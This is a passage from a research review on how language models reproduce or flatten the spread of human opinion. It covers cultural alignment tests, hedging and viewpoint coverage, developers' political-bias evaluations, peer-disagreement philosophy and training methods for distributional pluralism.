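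In other cases, models exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. If 60% of left-wing people and 40% of right-wing people support a policy, but a model puts support at 90% and 10%, the model overstates the gap between the groups fourfold and understates the standard deviation within each group (0.30 instead of 0.49).

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) reports a similar result. The study collected 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. Models chose between the same pairs after reading each person's age, sex and, in most tests, position on a left–right scale. The study then used these choices to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map, where distances between people reflect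 differences in their choices.

In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real people, a spread ratio of about 0.06 to 0.32. But one model, Qwen3-32B, exaggerated political divisions when the prompt explained which end of the political scale was left and which was right. Its left–right differences in support for proposals were about 2.7 times as large as the real ones in Chile, 1.2 to 1.6 times in France and 1.1 to 1.4 times in Brazil. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding of doubled group differences in post-trained models.

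The short descriptions probably account for some of the flattening. In Chile, 87% of participants had the same age, sex and political position as at least one other participant. At a temperature of zero, a model has to answer a question the same way for everyone with the same description, even if the real participants disagree. Ziaei's longer descriptions reduce this problem, but most of the post-trained models in that study still produced too little variety.

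### Is cultural alignment too unstable to measure?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many claims about a model's culture depend on how researchers ask the questions. They gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model replied with a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the differences between countries, so a change in format could make a model appear to match a different country.

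They also questioned whether prompts can make a model represent a particular country. When told to answer as people from 15 countries, the models were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9. Some of the gap may come from comparing single answers with national averages. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a yes-or-no question, they are only 0.10 apart, but a model that answers "yes" is 0.45 or more from both, as is any individual citizen. The result is therefore good evidence that a model's answer can't represent a population, but weaker evidence that its answers are erratic.

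In a third test, Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. They reproduced unequal preferences when the model had to favour one country, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. The ranking therefore doesn't describe the model's answers when it can decline to choose, although it may still describe the model's behaviour when it can't.

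More recent work supports much of the objection. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions, using 30 versions of the prompt. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, answers varied more with wording and random sampling than between models. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one to 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer that question or one on abortion, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the cultural map.

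Even so, all ten models that could be placed on the map were on its self-expression side when the prompt was neutral. This is evidence of a broad lean towards values more common in Western countries, at least in English. It doesn't show precisely which country a model resembles most, because a change of tone could move a model by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

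Daryani and colleagues reply that written percentages are less sensitive to wording. They cite correlations above 0.96 between the percentages Liu and colleagues obtained with original and reworded prompts. This is a good reason to trust written percentages more than single answers. But Ahnert and colleagues found only moderate agreement between written percentages when they changed the format and order of the options, and almost none in the smallest models. The large improvement from naming a country is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in all four assistants.

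Some results of the Chilean, French and Brazilian study depended on format. Swapping the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices. Labelling the ends of the political scale reversed the pattern of left–right divisions in Chile, where the correlation with the real divisions rose from −0.44 to 0.41. But in every version, the simulated people's positions varied much less than real people's. This low variation within populations is therefore a more secure finding than the direction or size of a simulated political divide.

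### Size across cultures

The evidence on whether larger models represent cultural variety better or worse is much weaker. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested three model sizes in each of three model families. The table shows the variance among Chileans simulated at temperature zero as a percentage of the variance among real Chileans.

| Family and parameters | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
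| Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion) | 1.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 4 (about 4, 12 and 31 billion) | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Ministral 3 (3, 8 and 14 billion) | 5.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Variety rose with size in Gemma 4 but not in the other two families. Reversing the order of the proposals lowered the largest Qwen3 model's figure from 6.2% to 1.9%, so its apparent advantage over the smaller models depended heavily on that order. All nine models were far below the human level.

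Nguyen and Ahmad also found no steady relationship between size and cultural position in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o's answers were noisier than those of GPT-4o-mini, a related but less capable model. Ziaei found the large gap between Western and other countries in the 70-billion-parameter model, but only a small one in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. These models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

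The effect of post-training on how models handle culture also differs between model families. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models prioritise cultural norms or a person's own preferences. Instruction tuning moved Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen towards personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms.

The strongest evidence that scale helps some countries more than others still comes from base models, where general ability predicted accuracy much better for Canada than for Pakistan. Khan and colleagues' objection applies to this evidence too, since the order of the answer options could have affected the difference between the two countries.

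## Does the wording of an answer show how contested the question is?

An assistant's wording often signals that a question is sensitive, but it is a poor guide to how divided people are. When assistants can answer freely, they often decline to take a side or set out several views, which forced-choice tests don't allow. A model that picks the same option every time in a forced-choice test can therefore sound undecided in conversation. Assistants also tend to cover fewer views once a user reveals an opinion, even though one user's opinion doesn't change how divided the public is.

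### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks whether children should look after their parents in old age, in a country where 55% of people say yes. These invented replies show four ways an assistant might respond:

| Reply | Example | Result in a forced-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes. They cared for you, so you should care for them." | Agree |
| Hedged verdict | "On balance yes, though many people would disagree." | Agree |
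| Balanced survey | "Some people see this as a duty. Others think the state should provide care." | No valid answer |
| Refusal | "That's a personal matter, so I can't advise you." | No valid answer |

The test treats a verdict and a hedged verdict as the same, although they would leave a reader with quite different impressions. It also can't distinguish a balanced survey of views from a refusal, and researchers who require a valid answer will see neither.

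Readers can't tell from any of the replies that people split 55/45. They can learn from the hedged verdict that many disagree, but "on balance" could describe the strength of the arguments or the number of people on each side. A number would be just as ambiguous, since "60% sure" could be a degree of belief or an estimate of public agreement. The balanced survey shows that people disagree, but its wording would be the same if 90% of them said yes.

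### Forced and unforced answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, compared how assistants respond with and without pressure to choose. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each proposition has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. They first gave the propositions and options to ten assistants from 2023 without insisting on a choice. Four never chose an option. The one that complied most often, a Mistral model, still gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

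The researchers then read 100 of the replies that did not choose an option. Of these, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and six were refusals. In 95 of the 100, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. At least 17 replies therefore combined this disclaimer with one-sided arguments, so the disclaimer is weak evidence that a reply is balanced.

One version of GPT-3.5 chose an option for only one of the 62 propositions when it was free not to. When Röttger and colleagues told it that it had to choose or the user would lose their job, it chose an option for 98% of them. They repeated the forced test with ten slightly different wordings, and on 39 propositions the model never switched between agreeing and disagreeing. A forced-choice test would make it look firmly decided on those 39, although it almost never took a side when it didn't have to. Most of the models in STAR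 likewise hedged unless Taubenfeld and colleagues told them to commit to one action.

On the other 23 propositions, GPT-3.5's forced answers sounded definite but depended on the prompt's wording. It agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance. The models' usual position changed from agreement to disagreement on about a third of the propositions, and never the reverse. Because the instructions still required a stance, these texts don't show how much the models normally hedge.

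### How many viewpoints a reply represents

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-trained models tend to write longer replies that combine information a base model would spread over several replies. Researchers use the term "Overton pluralism" for setting out several views in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people treat as reasonable in public debate.

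*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this range a single reply covers. The study used 15 political questions and 45 on other subjects, including whether children should look after their parents in old age. The 1,208 participants, a politically and demographically representative sample of Americans, each answered three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view and voted on at least ten statements by other people. They also read replies from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply represented their perspective.

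The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as holding a distinct viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group that held it gave an average rating of at least 4. The coverage of a reply is then:

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

Average coverage was 0.39 after adjusting for differences between questions, with individual models ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Combining the best-rated replies from all eight models raised coverage only to 0.69. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about two thirds of participants, and the other seven models covered none.

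Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The average was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a hypothetical reply that covered only the largest group's viewpoint on each question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.53. The researchers suggest that ratings in large groups vary more, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Another possible reason is that people with firm opinions give middling ratings to replies that describe both sides. If so, a careful, balanced reply could fail to satisfy any group and score zero.

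A perfect score may also be unrealistic. Only about 60 people answered each question, yet the researchers found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers, or about three people per viewpoint. A reply of ordinary length could hardly represent all 19 well.

Models do much better when they only have to mention a consideration. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested them on clinical decisions in which values conflict. Its simplest measure checks whether a reply mentions the values that favour each choice, and models averaged 0.85 on it, weighted by physicians' preferences. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but a reply can easily name a value without satisfying the people who hold it.

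*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that coverage also depends on whose viewpoints researchers collect and who judges them. A reply about ageing parents could cover every viewpoint in the American sample and still leave out views that are common elsewhere.

To test newer models without recruiting more people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for the political questions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, Grok 4 0.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, the lowest of all 11 models. These scores are less certain than those based on human ratings. Gemini's predictions ranked the original eight models much as people did, but put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.33 instead of 0.23, an error about three quarters the size of the gap between the best and worst models in the human ratings.

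### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, generally favours a balanced survey of views on moral questions. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, the assistant should describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should clearly condemn slavery and genocide. The spec also prohibits false neutrality and refusing to discuss a subject only because it is controversial. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should say yes, without calling the question complex.

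The rules also require the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A reader could then partly infer how opinion is divided from the space each view receives, although the most widely accepted view may not have the strongest evidence. But OpenAI's sample reply on raising taxes for the wealthy gives the two sides roughly equal space and doesn't indicate how many people support each. In another sample, the assistant flips an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side, so a researcher couldn't infer the model's leaning from its answer.

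OpenAI's guidance on expressing uncertainty covers gaps in knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests, facts that nobody can establish, and predictions. It doesn't list moral disagreement as a cause of uncertainty. It ranks confident right answers above hedged right ones, and hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones, which offers little help when people disagree about what is right. OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do.

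Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, describe each side in terms its supporters would accept, and try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. In training, Anthropic rewards Claude for certain character traits. One is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Another is to avoid personal opinions on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. This second trait depends on the subject rather than on whether people disagree about it.

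### How developers test their own products

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair makes requests from opposing sides, such as for arguments supporting Democratic and Republican health-care policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether both sides received equally good help, whether the replies acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Anthropic published these results:

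| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No more than 31% | No more than 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No more than 31% | No more than 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic says that the other four models acknowledged opposing views most often and that Llama 4 refused most often, which sets the upper limits for Gemini and GPT-5.

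Even-handedness measures how equally a model treats the two sides, not how cautious it is. A model that wrote two equally good, equally one-sided essays would get full marks whether the public was split 50/50 or 90/10. Gemini was the most even-handed model but acknowledged opposing views less often than either Claude model. That may have been appropriate, because some prompts asked for persuasive essays, and users may not want counterarguments in those.

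The models also ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and Claude's included Anthropic's rules on even-handedness. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts, which may have lowered their scores.

Anthropic checked Claude's grading with GPT-5, which agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades are right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

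OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It penalised replies that gave personal political opinions, covered only one side, amplified or dismissed the user's view, or refused without good reason. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%.

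OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. This is weak evidence about political replies, because most conversations aren't about politics.

Both companies tested their own products against their own rules, and both had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) reports that complaints about bias had become a business risk for AI companies, which also faced the Trump administration's new procurement rules. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outside researchers can repeat its test.

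Neutral-sounding replies don't necessarily cover more viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of seven of the same models. The models that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be due to chance.

### Disagreement or sensitivity?

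An assistant whose wording followed disagreement would hedge more when people split 50/50 than when they split 90/10. It would also hedge on private questions that divide people and give plain answers to political questions on which they mostly agree. This invented example compares such an assistant with one that hedges whenever the subject is political:

| Question | Human split | Hedged replies if they follow disagreement | Hedged replies if they follow the topic |
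|---|---|---|---|
| Political question 1 | 50/50 | 90% | 90% |
| Political question 2 | 90/10 | 10% | 90% |
| Caring for parents | 55/45 | 90% | 10% |
| Stealing a bicycle | 95/5 | 10% | 10% |

Both assistants hedge in half their replies, so comparing their average hedging rates doesn't distinguish them. They differ only on the political question that people broadly agree on and the private question that divides them.

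Existing tests lack much of what this comparison needs. After a pilot survey, Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped political questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so their benchmark has few cases where a plain answer would be expected. They also left the effect of hedging to future work. Anthropic notes that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion, but it weighted all its topics equally, so its results can't show whether models acknowledged opposing views more often on the topics that divided people most.

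Some evidence suggests that assistants answer differently depending on the topic. GPT-4 chose firmly on the private dilemmas in MoralChoice, including whether to help a dying parent end their life, but almost never took a side on the Political Compass propositions, even under pressure. But the two tests worded their questions differently, which could also explain the contrast.

Replies also don't seem to include many more viewpoints when there are more to cover. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found an average of 9.6 viewpoints on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. Multiplying these figures by the models' average coverage gives roughly three viewpoints per reply in both cases. This comparison is only a rough guide to hedging, because a question can have many viewpoints without people being evenly divided among them. On gay conversion therapy, two of the 13 viewpoints accounted for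 about 82% of participants.

Better evidence comes from varying what the user says about the same issue. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell consistently when the prompt revealed the user's belief. OpenAI found little or no bias with neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias with emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. How divided the public is doesn't depend on who asks, so wording that changes with the user's opinion can't be a reliable guide to that division.

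There is much less evidence on model size. In the unforced political test by Röttger and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose an option least often (6.5%), the 13-billion version most often (45.2%), and the 70-billion version fell in between. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, covered more viewpoints overall than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but fewer on the political questions (0.22 compared with 0.28). These two models come from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides size. A better test would match Anthropic's public prompts to opinion polls, add everyday questions that divide people, and compare several sizes of one model family.

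## Should a model's answers match the spread of opinion, and can they be made to?

Whether a model's answers should match the spread of opinion depends on what the model is for. A pollster who simulates a country needs the answers to divide as the country does, but someone who asks for advice about a sick father gains nothing if the model picks one of two opposite replies at random. Several training methods bring a model's answers or estimates much closer to the human distribution. Researchers have tested them only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and most of the methods can't distinguish a public that is divided from one that is unsure.

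### Four aims

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect a variety of views. Under distributional pluralism, it would say yes to the parental-care question in 55 conversations out of 100, because 55% of people do. Under Overton pluralism, it would set out all the reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model takes the perspective a user asks for, such as that of a particular religion or ethical theory. A fourth option, not on their list, is to give one considered judgment with as much doubt as the question deserves.

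Before a model can present the reasonable views, someone has to decide which views those are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If the definition is too loose, the reply treats weak positions as equal to strong ones. The researchers suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models have difficulty doing this.

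Steerable models raise a similar problem, because developers have to decide which perspectives to rule out. A broad label such as "conservative" can also reduce a varied group to a stereotype. Members of a group often disagree, so a model steered toward the group's views still needs some way to represent that disagreement.

### One adviser for millions

The best argument for proportional answers is that a large share of the public may get advice from a single model. Suppose everyone in the country asks the same model about parental care once a year, and a tenth of the people whose answer contradicts their view change their minds. If the answer is always yes, agreement rises from 55% to 59.5% in the first year and reaches 84% after ten. If the answer is yes 55% of the time, about 2.5% of the population switches in each direction every year, and agreement stays at 55%.

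The figures are invented, and real persuasion is less regular. But Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which models' advice affected users' judgments, and other work in which unfairness grew when many decision-makers relied on the same algorithm. Choosing among several assistants may not help much, because different models tended to take the same side in STAR.

Proportional answers make the advice each person gets depend on chance. Two sisters could describe their father in the same words, and the model might tell one that she must care for him and the other that she needn't. Neither would learn that the opposite answer had been almost as likely. In the example above, about 5% of the population would change their minds each year because of a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

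Proportional answers would also repeat views that few people want from an adviser. If 5% of people see nothing wrong with stealing a neighbour's bicycle, one user in 20 would be told that it is fine. Majorities can be wrong too, and a model that matched a prejudiced public would express the prejudice most of the time. Restricting the model to reasonable answers would reduce the harm, but the developer would then decide which public views count. The developer would also have to choose which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot used around the world. For many of the open-ended questions users ask, there may be no survey data.

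Proportional answers therefore suit simulation much better than advice. A reply that describes both sides and roughly how many people hold each view avoids giving users different verdicts by chance, and it probably pushes the public in one direction less than a firm verdict does. Developers' published rules already favour balanced replies on many contested questions, though they don't require figures for public support. Some users will still want a recommendation, which raises the question of how confident it should sound.

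### Does disagreement make confidence unreasonable?

If many thoughtful people disagree about a moral question, perhaps nobody is in a good position to be sure of the answer. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of peer disagreement. Your epistemic peer on a question is someone you would expect, setting aside your own reasoning about that question, to be as likely to be right as you are if the two of you disagree.

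Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of five friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, but a friend gets $45. Over many dinners, the friend's mental arithmetic has been exactly as reliable as yours. Christensen argues that you should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right. If 17 other diners had all got $45, it would be irrational to remain as sure of $43 as before, even if $43 turned out to be right.

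Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same conclusion, which he calls the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend judge a series of horse races and start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You could conclude that you were the better judge without checking a single result. Elga considers this absurd, so he argues that you should be only 50% sure in each case.

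In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) rejects the equal weight view. In one case, two people have the same evidence for a hypothesis. One is 70% confident in it, the other is slightly less confident, and each recognises that the other's confidence is reasonable. The equal weight view would require both to change their minds, although neither has made a mistake. Its defenders can avoid this result by insisting that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence, but Kelly thinks that is false.

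Kelly also objects that the equal weight view makes the spread of opinion the only thing that matters. If both people have misread the evidence, splitting the difference would make an unjustified conclusion reasonable. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

Kelly argued that people who have read the evidence correctly needn't change their minds when a peer disagrees. Christensen replies with the case of a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate doses. She should have her calculation checked even if she is in the unaffected 1%, because she can't tell that she is. Disagreement with a peer is also evidence of a possible mistake, and people who are right can't tell that they may ignore it.

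The equal weight view may also undermine itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that philosophers disagree about whether the view is true, so its supporters seem bound to become less confident in it. A later defence, *More hope for conciliationism*, argues that some view of this kind probably follows if evidence of our own fallibility should affect our other beliefs, but leaves open whether it should.

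Elga and Christensen agree about simple cases, but they differ over how confident we should be when we disagree about morality and politics. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer, someone as reliable as she is, about abortion. Elga concludes that Ann may keep her view. Christensen is more sceptical. Disagreement flourishes where evidence is scarce or people respond to it badly, and he thinks the supporters of many positions in such fields are too confident.

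Neither philosopher was writing about language models, and a model would have trouble using Elga's defence. Ann can discount Beth's opinion because Ann already has views on the related questions. A model could do the same only by relying on its own leanings on those questions. Those leanings are just as contested and may reflect little more than its training examples.

Peer disagreement is a reason for doubt, but that doesn't mean a model should be 55% confident when 55% of people agree. Elga notes that if 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic all get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident that they are right. This reasoning gives strange results when applied to a poll. Suppose that there is a right answer about parental care, that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and that 1,000 people answer independently, each with a 51% chance of being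 right. If they split 550 to 450, the odds that the majority is right are (0.51/0.49)^100, or about 55 to 1, which would justify 98% confidence. If each person had only a 49% chance of being right, the same split would justify 98% confidence that the majority is wrong.

Poll respondents share families, schools and news sources, so a poll is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. How much confidence it justifies depends on how reliable and independent the respondents are, and we can't infer either from the split alone.

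Doubt also doesn't remove the need to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we can treat a disagreement about what to do as a disagreement about whether a claim is true, but someone still has to choose. The person with an ailing father must either take him in or not. An adviser could be both definite and honest about the doubt by recommending taking him in and adding that the decision is very close.

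### Divided or unsure?

If people split 50/50 on a question, half may be sure of one answer and half of the other, or everyone may be torn between the two. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, illustrate this with Van Gogh's painting *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In one imagined population, half the viewers feel content because the riverside scene calms them, and the other half feel sad because it reminds them of a home far away. In another, every viewer is torn equally between contentment and sadness. A model that predicts 50/50 is perfectly calibrated for both populations.

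Entropy can separate the two if we know what people believe:

entropy of all answers = average entropy within each belief + information that the beliefs carry about the answers

Suppose half the country believes in a duty to repay one's parents and says yes to the parental-care question 90% of the time. The other half believes the state should provide care and says yes 20% of the time. Overall, 55% of answers are yes, and their entropy is 0.993 bits. Doubt within the two groups accounts for 0.596 bits of this, and the difference between the groups accounts for the other 0.397. If everyone had the same belief and a 55% chance of saying yes, all 0.993 bits would be doubt.

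When convinced people disagree, a good adviser would ask which values the user shares. When everyone is unsure, the adviser would ask for more facts, such as how ill the father is and what he wants, because these may settle the matter. An ordinary poll records only one answer per person, so it can't distinguish the two cases by itself. Asking the same people again later would help, because convinced people would usually repeat their answers and unsure people would often switch.

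### Wider answers without better information

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers less concentrated, but it adds no information about what people think. Suppose a model answers "agree" 98% of the time to both the parental-care question, on which people split 55/45, and the question of whether stealing a neighbour's bicycle is wrong, on which they split 95/5. A temperature of about 19 would bring the model's answers to 55/45 on both questions, and a temperature of about 1.3 would bring both to 95/5. Between these two values, raising the temperature reduces the error on parental care and increases the error on theft by the same amount, so the average total variation distance stays at 0.20, compared with 0.23 at a temperature of 1.

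Temperature also can't correct a model that favours the wrong side. If the model answered "disagree" 98% of the time on parental care, no temperature would raise "agree" above 50%. In longer replies, a very high temperature makes unsuitable words more likely, so some of the added variety is nonsense.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, instead added randomness inside the model using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal connections. Developers normally use dropout during training to prevent overfitting, but the researchers applied it while the models were answering. They applied it to 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier word. They tested 32 open models on the Moral Machine's trolley problems about self-driving cars.

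The baseline was the same model without dropout. As in Takemoto's study, the score was the distance between a model's nine-factor profile and the human one. At 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human profile, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. The distance for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two largest models tested, fell from 0.70 to 0.55. In the Qwen3 family, dropout moved all four models of up to 8 billion parameters closer to the human profile, but it moved the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models slightly further away.

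Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to people, but their entropy results don't really support this explanation. Dropout raised the entropy of each model's choices pooled over many scenarios. The average entropy within a single scenario hardly changed, so the models were about as sure of each choice as before. For example, if a model is completely certain of every choice and picks the first option in 900 of 1,000 scenarios, its pooled choices have an entropy of 0.47 bits. If it then picks the first option in only 600, with the same certainty, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits. Dropout may have had a similar effect here, perhaps by weakening a fixed habit.

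As with Takemoto's results, a closer profile doesn't show that a model matches how people divide on individual dilemmas. In a small check of individual answers, the researchers asked three people about 100 questions. Dropout reduced the squared error of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 0.369 to 0.263, but the researchers chose this model because it had gained the most on the main test.

The study didn't measure how dropout affects other abilities. Kwon and colleagues warn that dropout makes choices more variable and can worsen the match on particular factors, including age and species. They would prefer models to learn uncertainty from training data.

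### Learning from survey answers

Researchers can fine-tune a model on survey results to teach it how people answer. They give the model a respondent's background and a question, then adjust its probabilities for the option letters towards the shares in the survey. This serves the aim of matching the spread of opinion, mainly for research. But anyone who has collected enough answers to train the model could simply report those answers.

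For this reason, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) used the raw training sample as a baseline in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They drew small samples from five survey datasets: two rounds of the European Social Survey, the World Values Survey and two large Chinese surveys. They then compared the model's answers with the full survey on 20 questions from each dataset.

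After ordinary fine-tuning, the method adds a second stage in which the model learns how answers change when one background characteristic changes. Suppose a sample contains only 12 young, religious women from rural areas. Their answers about parental care would give a very imprecise estimate of what such women think. But the sample may contain many pairs of groups that differ only in whether people live in the countryside or a city. If rural people are usually more likely to say yes, the model can estimate the rural women's answers by applying that difference to the answers of similar women in cities. This assumes that living in the countryside has much the same effect on everyone, which may not be true.

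The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey. The raw sample's distance was 0.135.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on the survey | 0.808 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.119 |
| Both stages | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.103 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was only slightly better than the raw sample for the Qwen models and slightly worse for Llama. The full method was clearly better than the sample, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it needs 53% to 69% less survey data for similar accuracy. Model size made very little difference. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, was further from people's answers than the 4-billion-parameter model before training and only 0.003 closer afterward.

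The second stage helped less when both the questions and the populations were new to the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.281 without training to 0.185 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.180 after both stages, so almost all the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison covers accuracy, robustness and the amount of data needed, but not the training's effect on a model's other abilities.

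### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of tasks whose answers vary. Their dataset draws on more than 40 sources and contains over 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, people's preferences between chatbot replies, poems and random draws of numbers. The method teaches a model both to match the spread of answers in a population and to adapt to a particular person.

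Each training sequence begins with a description of a task or person, followed by many examples in random order. For a survey respondent, the examples are questions with that person's answers. The researchers apply the usual cross-entropy loss only to the answers. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything such a person might say. By the tenth answer, it has nine others to learn from and can narrow its predictions. The researchers train on the data only once, because repetition could make the model overconfident in those answers.

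They trained the base versions of three models and compared them with the untouched base models and the developers' own assistants. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences from people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, which was not in the training data:

| Model | Base | Developer's assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
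| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |

Spectrum Tuning is a large improvement over the assistants but only a modest one over the base models. Across seven datasets and three models, it beat the base model in ten comparisons, matched it in ten and did worse in one. Its more practical advantage is that the tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models.

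Ordinary post-training can make a model much worse at adapting to individual people. When Gemma predicted World Values Survey respondents' answers from some of their other answers, its calibration error was 1.5 percentage points for the base model, 22.3 for the assistant version and 0.6 after Spectrum Tuning. The assistant's accuracy was only about two points below the others', so its main problem was overconfidence. Across the whole dataset, ordinary post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

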